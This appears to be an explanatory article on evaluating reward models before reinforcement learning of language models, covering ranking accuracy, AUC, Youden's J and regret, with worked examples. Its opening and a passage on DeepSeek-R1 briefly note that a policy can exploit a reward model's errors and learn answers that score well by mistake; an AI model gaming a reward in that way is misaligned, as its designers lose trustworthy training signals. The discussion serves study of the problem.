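# Choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning: ranking accuracy, AUC and regret

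## Reward models, candidate completions and the choice made before training

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in training a language model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model will tend to produce whatever the procedure scores highly, including answers that scored well by mistake. Someone must therefore choose the scoring procedure before training starts, often from a large number of candidates. They have to test the candidates on existing answers, because a full training run with each one would cost too much.

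### The policy and what scores it

The *policy* is the language model being trained. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over *completions*, the texts it could write in reply. Ideally, training would directly raise the average quality of those completions. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) call a function that exactly defines the intended behaviour a ground truth reward, and note that designers can rarely specify one. No formula exists for a helpful reply to a worried customer. Even in mathematics, the usual checks ignore the intermediate steps, and unit tests cover only some of the inputs a program will receive. Designers therefore train the policy on a substitute reward and hope that true quality rises with it.

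A *reward model* is a substitute learned from examples. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the standard construction. Annotators read two completions of the same prompt and mark the better one. The designer takes an existing language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and its completion, and trains the result on the marked pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, links the numbers to the annotators' choices. Under it, the probability that the chosen completion *y*<sub>c</sub> beats the rejected completion *y*<sub>r</sub> depends only on the difference between their scores, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

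$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *s*(*x*, *y*) is the score of completion *y* for prompt *x*. The loss is 0.69 when the two completions have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen completion leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it may represent different levels of quality on different prompts.

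*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reward models that the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained while developing its reasoning model of the same name. The first, for helpfulness, learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model supplied the preferences by judging each pair four times, with the order of the two answers assigned at random, and the developers kept only the pairs whose averaged scores differed clearly. They also kept chosen and rejected answers comparable in length across the data set, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long answers. The second, for safety, learned from 106,000 prompts with answers individually labelled safe or unsafe.

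A *verifier* is any scorer that judges whether a completion is correct or acceptable, usually by returning 1 for accept and 0 for reject. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes several kinds. Some programs extract the final answer and compare it with an answer key. Others run or check the completion itself, such as test suites for code and proof checkers for formal proofs. A language model can also act as the judge, and a reward model becomes a verifier once someone sets a passing score.

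DeepSeek-R1's training used both rules and learned reward models. Mathematics, code and logic were scored only by rules, partly because retraining a learned reward model takes a lot of compute and partly because a policy can exploit the model's errors during large-scale training. General requests have no answer key, so there was little alternative to a learned model.

### How a score improves the output

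The simplest way to use a scorer is *best-of-n* selection, which doesn't change the policy. The policy generates *n* completions of a prompt, and the scorer rates them. The user receives the one with the highest score, and the other scores have no further effect.

Reinforcement learning uses all the scores. Most current methods are policy-gradient methods, which raise the expected score by small changes to the policy's parameters. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, the policy first writes a group of completions for each prompt. DeepSeek-AI drew 16 completions for each of 32 questions, or 512 completions per step. The scorer rates every one. The algorithm then compares each completion with the others in its own group:

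$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}{\mathrm{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}$$

The *advantage* of a completion is its score minus the average score for its prompt. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of that prompt's scores, which puts easy and hard prompts on a common scale. The algorithm makes completions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To limit the change, it caps the benefit from moving a completion's probability too far in a single update and penalises distance from a reference copy of the policy.

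Suppose a verifier accepts 4 of 16 completions. The average reward is 0.25, each accepted completion has an advantage of 1.73, and each rejected one has −0.58. If the verifier accepts only one, that completion has an advantage of 3.87. If it accepts all 16 or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Gupta and Joshi note that groups of completions with identical rewards are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

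Like the Bradley-Terry loss, the group comparison depends only on the differences between scores on the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score on one prompt also raises the group's average by 10, so the advantages don't change. Best-of-n selection is also unaffected, because the completions stay in the same order.

### Scored completions

The tests that compare reward models before training all use a data set of prompts, with several completions for each prompt. The completions for one prompt form a *candidate pool*. Each completion has a score *s* from the reward model under test and a *true quality* *q*, the grade that the designer wants the score to track. The table shows an invented pool of four completions, with the advantage that GRPO would compute from the scores.

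| Completion | Score *s* | Advantage | True quality *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.34 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.0 | +0.45 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.45 | 0.2 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.34 | 0.3 |

Best-of-4 selection would return A, although B is better. A GRPO step would push the policy towards A more strongly than towards B, and away from D more strongly than from C, although D is slightly better than C. The step would still raise the probability of both good completions and lower that of both poor ones. Whether this reward model is good enough depends on which of these results we choose to count, and metrics that count different results can rank different reward models first.

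To test a second reward model, the designer adds a column with its scores for the same prompts and completions. The team grades the completions once and can reuse those grades for every candidate reward model, as long as the completions still resemble what the policy generates.

### Where the true quality comes from

Human judgement is the source closest to what designers of chat systems want, but it is expensive. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. A modest test set of 500 prompts with eight completions each contains 14,000 pairs, so labelling every pair would cost at least $14,000 with humans and less than $140 with a model. By Lambert's rule of thumb, human labels have high noise and low bias, and synthetic labels the reverse. Collecting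 more synthetic labels would not fix their bias, because averaging only removes noise.

A preference label records which of two completions is better, but usually not by how much. Shang and colleagues observe that such labels are attractive because annotators can supply them without anyone having to specify the ground truth reward. A designer who wants a numerical *q* for each completion must ask for ratings or estimate it from many comparisons.

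Where questions have definite answers, an answer key or a test suite supplies *q* as 1 or 0. Once someone has written the key, grading each further answer takes almost no extra work. These grades can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected, which found that 38.5 per cent were correct, most often written in a different language, format or notation. Errors also appear in 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems. A key that covers only the final answer gives full marks to a correct result reached through faulty reasoning.

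Researchers who study reward models often use a third source, a *gold reward model*. They take one reward model, generally a large one, treat its scores as the truth, and measure how well other reward models agree with it. This makes controlled experiments possible, because grading takes only computing time and the gold model can grade any number of completions, including those that a policy writes late in training, when human grading would be slow and expensive. The drawback is that *q* now means agreement with the gold model, whose errors count as truth.

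### Why there are many candidates, and few training runs

A team usually has more than one reward model to choose from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys the designs. Discriminative reward models produce a number through an added output layer. Generative reward models use the language model's ability to generate text, either taking the score from the probability of a word such as "yes" or having the model write a critique before its verdict. Designers can also choose whether to score only the finished answer or each step of the reasoning, and can vary the training data and the loss.

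Each design yields several scorers. A *checkpoint* is a reward model saved at one point in its own training, and most teams save many because a later one is not always better. Results also vary with the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples. Three designs, each trained with three seeds and saved at ten checkpoints per run, make 90 candidates. The same model may also judge differently under different instructions, so the list can grow without any training. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, chose a verifier of statements about videos from four existing models. Each could answer at once or write out its reasoning first, which made eight options. They then used the selected verifier to pick among another model's answers.

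The direct way to compare 90 reward models would be to train 90 policies and keep the best. In *Glasseek* (2026), a study of models that search for information, a reinforcement-learning run of only 100 steps on a model with 9 billion parameters took about 1,536 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Ninety such runs would take about 138,000 GPU-hours. If they ran on H100 processors, they would cost about $344,000 at $2.49 an hour, the rental price that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses for its cost estimates. Scoring a fixed pool of completions is far cheaper because the policy generates nothing new and no parameters change.

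Larger models make the comparison impractical. DeepSeek-AI reports 101,000 GPU-hours, or about 202,000 dollars, for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without worked examples, and a further 41,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1 itself. The reward model can add to the compute required. In *DeepTrans* (2025), a translation project, a large language model served as the reward model and occupied 8 of the 16 processors. The reinforcement learning took about 2,000 GPU-hours, compared with roughly one for the supervised training before it.

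Time is often scarcer than money. Lambert describes how the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors. Waiting three weeks to test each checkpoint would be impractical. Even then, one run per reward model would not show reliably which is best, because the outcome also depends on the learning rate and the random seed, and the final evaluation is noisy. When the Olmo 3 team repeatedly evaluated the same models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points. Two policies that score one point apart on that test may therefore be equally good, even if they were trained with different reward models.

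The checkpoint therefore has to be chosen using numbers computed from a scored pool, which leaves the question of which number to use. A reward model with a better test result does not always produce a better policy. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), several methods produced reward models for simulated control tasks. These models differed markedly in how well they predicted held-out preferences, yet the policies trained on them performed about equally across 12 tasks. The experiments used previously recorded data, a very different setting from training a language model that writes new completions at every step.

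The other question is whether a team should use any number to decide if training can start at all. Picking the highest of 90 results always selects a reward model, even when all 90 are too poor to train on. To reject them all, a team needs a minimum standard and some reason to believe that a reward model that meets it will improve the policy.

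## Ranking accuracy and AUC: two measures of correct ordering

A reward model ranks the completions in a candidate pool, and the most direct test is to compare that ranking with their true quality. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better completion gets the higher score. It is usually the main metric reported for reward models trained on preferences. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is more common when each completion is either correct or incorrect. Both measures count correctly ordered pairs, and they differ mainly in which pairs they include.

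### Ranking accuracy

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy for a single prompt *x*. The evaluator draws pairs of completions *y* and *y*′ and checks whether the difference in score has the same sign as the difference in true quality:

$$\mathrm{acc}(x) = \Pr\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(s(x,y)-s(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(q(x,y)-q(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

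The sign is 1 if the difference is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The accuracy on a set of prompts is the average of the accuracies on each prompt.

The completions A to D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and true qualities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. The reward model orders four of the six pairs correctly (A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D) and gets two wrong, because it places A above B and C above D. Its accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67.

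Statisticians have long used a closely related number, Kendall's tau, to compare two rankings. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs. For this pool it is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. If there are no ties, every pair falls into one of the two groups, so

$$\tau = 2\,\mathrm{acc} - 1$$

Random scores give an accuracy of 0.5 and a tau of 0 on average. A completely reversed order gives an accuracy of 0 and a tau of −1. The two numbers contain the same information, so switching from one to the other will not change which reward model a team chooses.

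Ranking accuracy depends on how ties are scored. Under the formula of Razin and colleagues, a tied score counts as right only if the true qualities are also equal. A reward model that gave every completion the same score would therefore have an accuracy of 0 on pairs of unequal quality, which is worse than guessing. The common alternative gives half a point for a tied score, so the same model would have an accuracy of 0.5. This rule also preserves the relation with the version of Kendall's tau that divides by all pairs.

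The rule for ties hardly matters for a reward model with a numerical output layer, which rarely gives two completions the same score. It matters a great deal for a judge that gives marks out of ten, and even more for a verifier. If a verifier accepts 4 of 16 completions, 72 of the 120 pairs are tied. Two teams that treat ties differently could publish very different accuracies for the same verifier.

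Ties in true quality cause a separate problem. Suppose an answer key marks 4 of 16 completions correct. Only 48 of the 120 pairs contain one correct and one incorrect completion. A reward model that scored all four correct completions above the other twelve would order those 48 pairs perfectly. But it would almost never give two completions the same score, so under the strict formula it would fail on nearly all of the remaining 72 pairs, and its accuracy would be about 0.4. Evaluators avoid this by drawing only pairs of unequal quality, which the definition allows because it works with any distribution of pairs.

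The pairs from one prompt are also far from independent. Sixteen completions give 120 pairs but only 16 scores, and one badly misjudged completion can put 15 pairs in the wrong order. An evaluator who wants error bars should therefore resample whole prompts. Treating the 60,000 pairs from 500 prompts as separate observations would make the result look much more certain than it is.

### One completion against several rivals

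A harder version of the test requires the reward model to score the best completion above several others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses this format for most of its 1,865 prompts. Each of these prompts comes with one correct completion and three incorrect ones, and the reward model passes only if it gives the correct one the highest score. Random scores pass 25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent on single pairs. Malik and colleagues chose the lower baseline to leave more room between weak and strong reward models.

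Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can score differently on the four-way test. For example, on 100 prompts with three comparisons each, two models might each get 30 of the 300 comparisons wrong, for a pairwise accuracy of 90 per cent. The first makes one mistake on each of 30 prompts, so it scores 70 per cent on the four-way test. The second gets all three comparisons wrong on ten prompts and makes no other mistakes, so it scores 90 per cent. The second model is better for best-of-*n* selection because it finds the correct completion more often.

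The overall score also depends on how a benchmark weights its parts. RewardBench 2 averages its six domains equally, although one contains 495 prompts and another 102. A prompt in the small domain therefore counts almost five times as much as one in the large domain. Malik and colleagues also tested language models as judges, asking them both to pick the best of four completions and to rate each one separately, and reported whichever method gave the better result. A judge of this kind had the highest average in their 2025 results, 77.2 per cent.

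The smallest domain, Ties, contains questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model passes the accuracy part only if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. A further part requires the margin between correct and incorrect answers to be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest scores among the correct answers. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green", and "green" barely above a wrong answer, would order the answers correctly but fail this part.

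### The ROC curve and the area under it

When a reward model is used as a verifier with a set pass mark, its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct completions it accepts, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of incorrect completions it accepts. Lowering the pass mark can raise both rates and never reduces either. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting TPR against FPR for every possible pass mark.

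Suppose a pool has three correct completions, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three incorrect ones, with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The pass mark can then produce these results:

| Accept scores of at least | Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
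| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |

The curve starts at (0, 0), where the verifier accepts nothing, and joins these points with straight lines. The area under it is 0.72. A perfect ordering gives an area of 1, because the curve reaches the top before the verifier accepts any incorrect completion. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

Counting pairs gives the same number. AUC is the probability that a random correct completion scores higher than a random incorrect one, with half a point for a tie. This pool has nine such pairs. The correct completion at 0.9 beats all three incorrect ones, the one at 0.6 beats two, and the one at 0.4 beats one and ties with another, which gives 3, 2 and 1.5 points. The total is 6.5 out of 9, or 0.72.

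### Within-prompt and pooled AUC

If all the completions answer the same prompt, AUC is simply ranking accuracy on the pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect completion, with the half-point rule for ties. For a prompt with *m* correct completions and *k* incorrect ones,

$$\mathrm{AUC}(x) = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{incorrect}} \Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big)$$

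The *within-prompt AUC* of a test set is an average of this number over the prompts. A prompt is excluded if its completions are all correct or all incorrect, because it has no correct and incorrect completions to compare.

The average can weight each prompt equally or each pair equally, and the two results can differ noticeably. A prompt with 8 correct completions out of 16 has 64 pairs, while a hard prompt with only one correct completion out of 16 has 15. If a reward model orders 60 of the 64 pairs and 9 of the 15 correctly, the average is 0.77 over the two prompts and 0.87 over all the pairs. Weighting pairs equally gives more weight to prompts of middling difficulty, so it can hide poor results on hard ones.

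*Pooled AUC* compares every correct completion in the test set with every incorrect one, even when they come from different prompts. If there are *N* prompts with the same number of completions each, at most one comparison in *N* is between completions of the same prompt. With 500 prompts, at least 99.8 per cent of the comparisons are between completions of different prompts.

A reward model can have a high AUC when completions from all prompts are pooled, yet be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one to the same prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90 per cent of their completions correct, and half are hard, with 10 per cent correct. A scorer gives 1 to every completion of an easy prompt and 0 to every completion of a hard one. 90 per cent of the correct completions and 10 per cent of the incorrect ones then score 1, so the pooled AUC is 0.90. Within each prompt all the scores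 are equal, so the within-prompt AUC is 0.5, and a policy trained with GRPO would learn nothing from this scorer.

*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar shortcut in a related task: predicting whether a policy will answer a question correctly, given its earlier successes and failures. Some policies are much stronger than others, so a model can reduce its training loss by learning which policies are strong and ignoring the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the model partly on pairs of questions put to the same policy. Any amount added to all of that policy's scores cancels when two of them are compared, as it does between completions of one prompt.

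Their results also show why a reported AUC or accuracy needs a description of the pairs used to compute it. On questions for the policy DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an ordinary prediction model had a within-group AUC of 0.840 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.675. A version retrained at every step had an AUC of 0.757 and an accuracy of 0.876. The two measures can disagree about which model is better only if they use different pairs, weights or rules for ties.

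Pooled AUC is the better measure when a single score threshold applies to every prompt, because scores then need to be comparable across prompts. A team that turns a reward model into a verifier, for example, needs a score of 3 to mean roughly the same on an algebra problem as on a geometry problem. Data filtering, which Malik and colleagues list among the common uses of reward models, has the same requirement. A filter that keeps every completion above a fixed score will discard good answers to prompts whose scores tend to be low.

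Pooled AUC is a poor measure for best-of-*n* selection and for GRPO, which only compare completions of the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss also doesn't determine the overall level of the scores on a prompt. A reward model trained with it could order the completions of every prompt perfectly and still have a mediocre pooled AUC, because its scores run high on some prompts and low on others. A team that chose by pooled AUC might reject this reward model, even though these differences between prompts don't affect the advantages in GRPO.

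If a data set has just one completion per prompt, as in many tests of verifiers, only the pooled figure is available. That figure may partly reflect how well the verifier recognises easy questions.

### AUC for a verifier that only accepts or rejects

A verifier that returns 1 or 0 has no pass mark to vary. Its ROC curve has a single point between the two ends, at its false positive rate and true positive rate. *Youden's J*, named after the statistician William Youden, measures how far this point lies above the diagonal that represents guessing:

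$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

AUC follows directly from *J*. Draw a random correct completion and a random incorrect one. The pair earns a full point if the verifier accepts the correct completion and rejects the incorrect one. It earns half a point if both get the same verdict, and nothing if the verdicts are the wrong way round. The average is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\mathrm{FPR} + (1-\mathrm{TPR})(1-\mathrm{FPR})\big] = \frac{1+J}{2}$$

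A verifier that accepts at random has a *J* of 0 and an AUC of 0.5, however often it accepts. A negative *J* means the verifier accepts incorrect completions at a higher rate than correct ones. *J* also scales the average learning signal when a verifier's errors are random.

Reducing scores to verdicts usually loses information. In the pool of six completions above, the full scores had an AUC of 0.72, but a pass mark of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.4 gives a *J* of 0.33 and therefore an AUC of 0.67.

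The formula requires error rates with the right denominators, which published figures do not always provide. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, counted the errors two verifiers made on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. In one case it rejected 0.028672 because the answer key had the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. A language-model verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 incorrect ones, including a response that was mostly empty answer boxes.

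Cai and colleagues divide all these counts by 500, the total number of answers, but *J* requires the false negatives as a share of the correct answers and the false positives as a share of the incorrect ones. They report 10.4 per cent false negatives and no false positives for the rule checker, and 16.2 and 33.6 per cent for the language model. Subtracting these percentages from 1 gives the share of all answers that each verifier judged correctly, which is 0.896 for the rule checker and 0.502 for the language model. Gupta and Joshi repeat the percentages in their review without mentioning the denominator, so a reader might mistake these shares for *J* and calculate incorrect AUCs of 0.948 and 0.751.

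If *P* of the 500 answers were correct, the language model's *J* was

$$J = 1 - \frac{81}{P} - \frac{168}{500-P}$$

No value of *P* makes this larger than 0.035, so the language model's AUC on these answers was at most 0.52, which is only slightly better than chance.

For the rule checker, *J* is 1 − 52/*P*, which depends more on *P*, the number of correct answers. Cai and colleagues report that the same model solved 52.0 per cent of MATH-500 before training, or about 260 problems. If that figure came from a rule checker that also missed correct answers, it is too low, and adding back the 52 missed here would give 312. The table shows both cases.

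| Verifier on MATH-500 | Assumed correct answers | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted | *J* | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 260 | 20.0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Rule checker | 312 | 16.7% | 0% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Language model | 260 | 31.2% | 70.0% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Language model | 312 | 26.0% | 89.4% | −0.15 | 0.42 |

The rule checker's figures fit other evidence fairly well. Gupta and Joshi cite average true positive rates of 0.86 to 0.93 for rule-based checkers in mathematics. The language model's figures are harder to interpret. When Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a language-model judge's rewards, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 25.2 to 29.6 per cent. If the judge could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, this improvement would need another explanation. The 500 answers may not be typical of those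 the judge scored during training.

*J* and AUC are easy to calculate when a source gives separate rates for correct and incorrect completions. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model used as a verifier, accepted 2.0 per cent of incorrect responses and rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones, which gives a *J* of 0.59 and an AUC of 0.79. The incorrect responses were artificially corrupted and may be easier to detect than the mistakes a policy makes.

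*J* can never exceed the true positive rate, so that rate alone sets an upper limit on the AUC. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers recognise only 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers on general science questions. Even if they never accepted a wrong answer, their AUC would be between 0.68 and 0.79. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, a rule verifier had an AUC of 0.61 against human labels on general questions, which means a *J* of only 0.22. A continuous score, based on the probability that the policy gave to the reference answer, had an AUC of about 0.90 on the same comparison.

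### What the order of the scores leaves out

Ranking accuracy and AUC depend only on which of two scores is higher. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. To measure that separation, they use the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores over the completions that the policy is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn completions. Two reward models can have the same accuracy but very different reward variances.

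The gaps between scores can change what training does even after GRPO has put the scores on a common scale. In the pool of completions A to D, the best completion, B, has an advantage of +0.45. If A's score rises from 2 to 10 and the other scores stay the same, the order and the accuracy of 0.67 don't change. But the average rises to 2.5 and B's advantage falls to −0.34, so the training step would make B less likely.

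Both measures also give every wrong pair equal weight. Scoring a dangerous answer above a safe one lowers accuracy as much as misordering two adequate answers that differ slightly in wording. AUC likewise treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. A verifier's *J* falls by 0.05 whether it accepts an extra 5 per cent of incorrect completions or rejects an extra 5 per cent of correct ones. A team may have good reasons to consider one of these errors much worse than the other.

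Neither measure depends on where in the ranking a mistake occurs. With 16 completions, a reward model that swaps only the best two still orders 119 of 120 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 99.2 per cent, but best-of-16 selection would return the second-best completion. If it swapped only the worst two instead, the accuracy would be the same and selection would return the best completion.

Ranking accuracy and AUC are averages, so they don't measure whether mistakes are spread across prompts or concentrated on a few. Suppose a checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 20 per cent of the right ones. Its AUC is 0.90 whether it rejects a few correct answers on every prompt or all of them on one prompt in five. In the second case, those prompts provide no training signal. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that real failures cluster. In one study, rule-checker failures on eight completions of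 the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no clustering and 1 means the completions always failed together. The shared difficulty of the prompt may explain part of this.

### Why the start of the ROC curve can matter more than the area

The left-hand end of the ROC curve describes a verifier with a very strict pass mark, when it accepts few or no incorrect completions. This part contributes little to the total area, but it can decide how many of the accepted completions are right. If a share π of the completions is correct, the share of correct completions among those accepted is

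$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The share of accepted completions that are correct depends heavily on π, the share of all completions that are correct. *J* and AUC do not depend on π if the two error rates stay the same. With AceMath-7B-RM's rates, 97 per cent of accepted completions would be correct if half of all completions were correct. On hard problems where only 1 per cent of completions are correct, the figure would be 23 per cent. Incorrect completions then outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1, so even with a false positive rate of 2 per cent, more incorrect completions than correct ones would be accepted.

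Two verifiers with the same AUC can give very different results. A strict verifier might accept 40 per cent of correct completions and no incorrect ones, while a lenient one might accept all the correct completions and 60 per cent of the incorrect ones. Both have a *J* of 0.4 and an AUC of 0.7. Suppose 10 per cent of the policy's completions are correct, and best-of-*n* selection chooses at random among those with the highest score.

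| Completions sampled | Correct choice, strict verifier | Correct choice, lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 15% |
| 100 | 98% | 16% |

With four completions, the two verifiers perform about equally well. With 100, the strict verifier almost always accepts at least one completion, and any it accepts is correct. The lenient verifier accepts about 64, of which only about ten are correct, and further sampling doesn't improve that proportion. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar theoretical result, that the ROC curve near zero false positives limits the accuracy a policy can reach with an imperfect verifier, and that this limit cannot be predicted from measurements made with few samples.

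A strict verifier has a drawback in reinforcement learning, though. In a group of 16 completions with the same 10 per cent chance of being correct, the strict verifier would accept none about half the time, and every completion in those groups would have zero advantage. The lenient verifier would nearly always accept some completions and reject others, but most of those it accepted would be wrong. The strict end of the curve matters most when the user sees only the top-scoring completion or when correct completions are rare.

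A *partial AUC* concentrates on this region by measuring the area only up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 1 per cent. It needs much more data than the full AUC. The rule checker in the MATH-500 test made no false positives, but the test included only about 240 incorrect answers. By the usual 95 per cent standard, that result is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 1.2 per cent. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, an evaluator would need about 3,000 incorrect answers with no false positives.

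## Regret: what a wrong choice costs

Regret is the true quality of the best option available minus the true quality of the option chosen. Choosing the worse of two completions therefore produces almost no regret if they are nearly equal, and more regret as the difference in quality grows. Researchers use the word for three separate losses, which come from choosing a worse completion, training a worse policy or choosing a worse reward model.

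### Selection regret

*Selection regret* is the loss within one candidate pool. For *n* completions of a prompt, with scores *s*<sub>i</sub> and true qualities *q*<sub>i</sub>, it is

$$\mathrm{SR}_n(x) = \max_i q_i - q_{\hat\imath}, \qquad \hat\imath = \arg\max_i s_i$$

In the pool of completions A to D, A has the highest score and a quality of 0.6, while B has the highest quality, 0.9. The selection regret is 0.3.

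The result depends on *n*. The table shows the result for pools that contain only some of these four completions, averaged over every possible pool of each size.

| Pool size *n* | Quality of the best completion | Quality of the chosen completion | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

As the number of completions, *n*, rises from one to three, the chosen completion gets better, but regret also rises because the best available completion improves faster. A team should therefore compare two reward models at the same *n*, preferably the *n* it will use.

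For a verifier that accepts or rejects, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from What We HAVE*, a study of robots handling ambiguous objects, derive the expected result of best-of-*n* selection. They assume that a share *p* of the candidates is correct and that the verifier judges each one correctly with the same probability *v*. It then accepts a share *Q* = *pv* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*), and the chance of choosing a correct candidate is

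$$\big(1-(1-Q)^n\big)\frac{pv}{Q} + (1-Q)^n\,\frac{p(1-v)}{1-Q}$$

The first term covers pools with at least one accepted candidate, and the second covers pools in which the verifier rejects everything and the choice is random. With *n* = 2 and both *p* and *v* at 0.9, the chance of choosing a correct candidate is 0.97. A perfect verifier would succeed whenever the pool contained a correct candidate, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, or 0.99 here. The selection regret is the perfect verifier's chance of success minus the actual verifier's, shown below for a verifier that is right 90 per cent of the time.

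| *n* | Regret if 90% of candidates are correct | Regret if 10% of candidates are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The verifier's AUC is 0.90 in both columns. Li and colleagues prove that any verifier with an accuracy above 50 per cent does better than taking a single sample. This holds on the hard prompts too, where the success rate rises from 10 to 50 per cent, but a perfect verifier would have reached almost 100 per cent with the same 100 samples.

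### Policy regret

*Policy regret* is the true quality lost by training on the reward model instead of on true quality itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it for language models with a limit on how far training may move the policy. They measure this movement by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the trained policy gives every completion the same probability as the initial policy π<sub>0</sub>, and grows as the two distributions separate. If *J*(π) is the average true quality of a policy's completions, the regret is

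$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_0) < \lambda$$

The maximum and minimum are taken over all policies within the limit λ. Suppose the best of these policies has an average quality of 0.80 and the worst 0.30. A policy with an average quality of 0.65 then has a regret of (0.80 − 0.65)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30.

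Nobody can find the best policy within the limit for a real language model, and the KL divergence at the end of training is hard to control. Wen and colleagues therefore use a stand-in, the *normalised drop ratio* (NDR). They train one policy, π, on the reward model under test and another, π\*, on a gold reward model with the same settings, and compare the two improvements:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

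A higher ratio means a smaller loss, despite the name. If the initial policy has an average quality of 0.50, and training raises it to 0.75 with the gold model but to 0.65 with the reward model, the ratio is 0.15/0.25 = 0.60. Training on the reward model achieved 60 per cent of the possible improvement and missed the other 40 per cent. A ratio of 1 means no loss, 0 means no improvement, and a negative ratio means training made the policy worse. In the paper, the sentence under the formula swaps the two policies, so a reader could interpret the ratio backwards.

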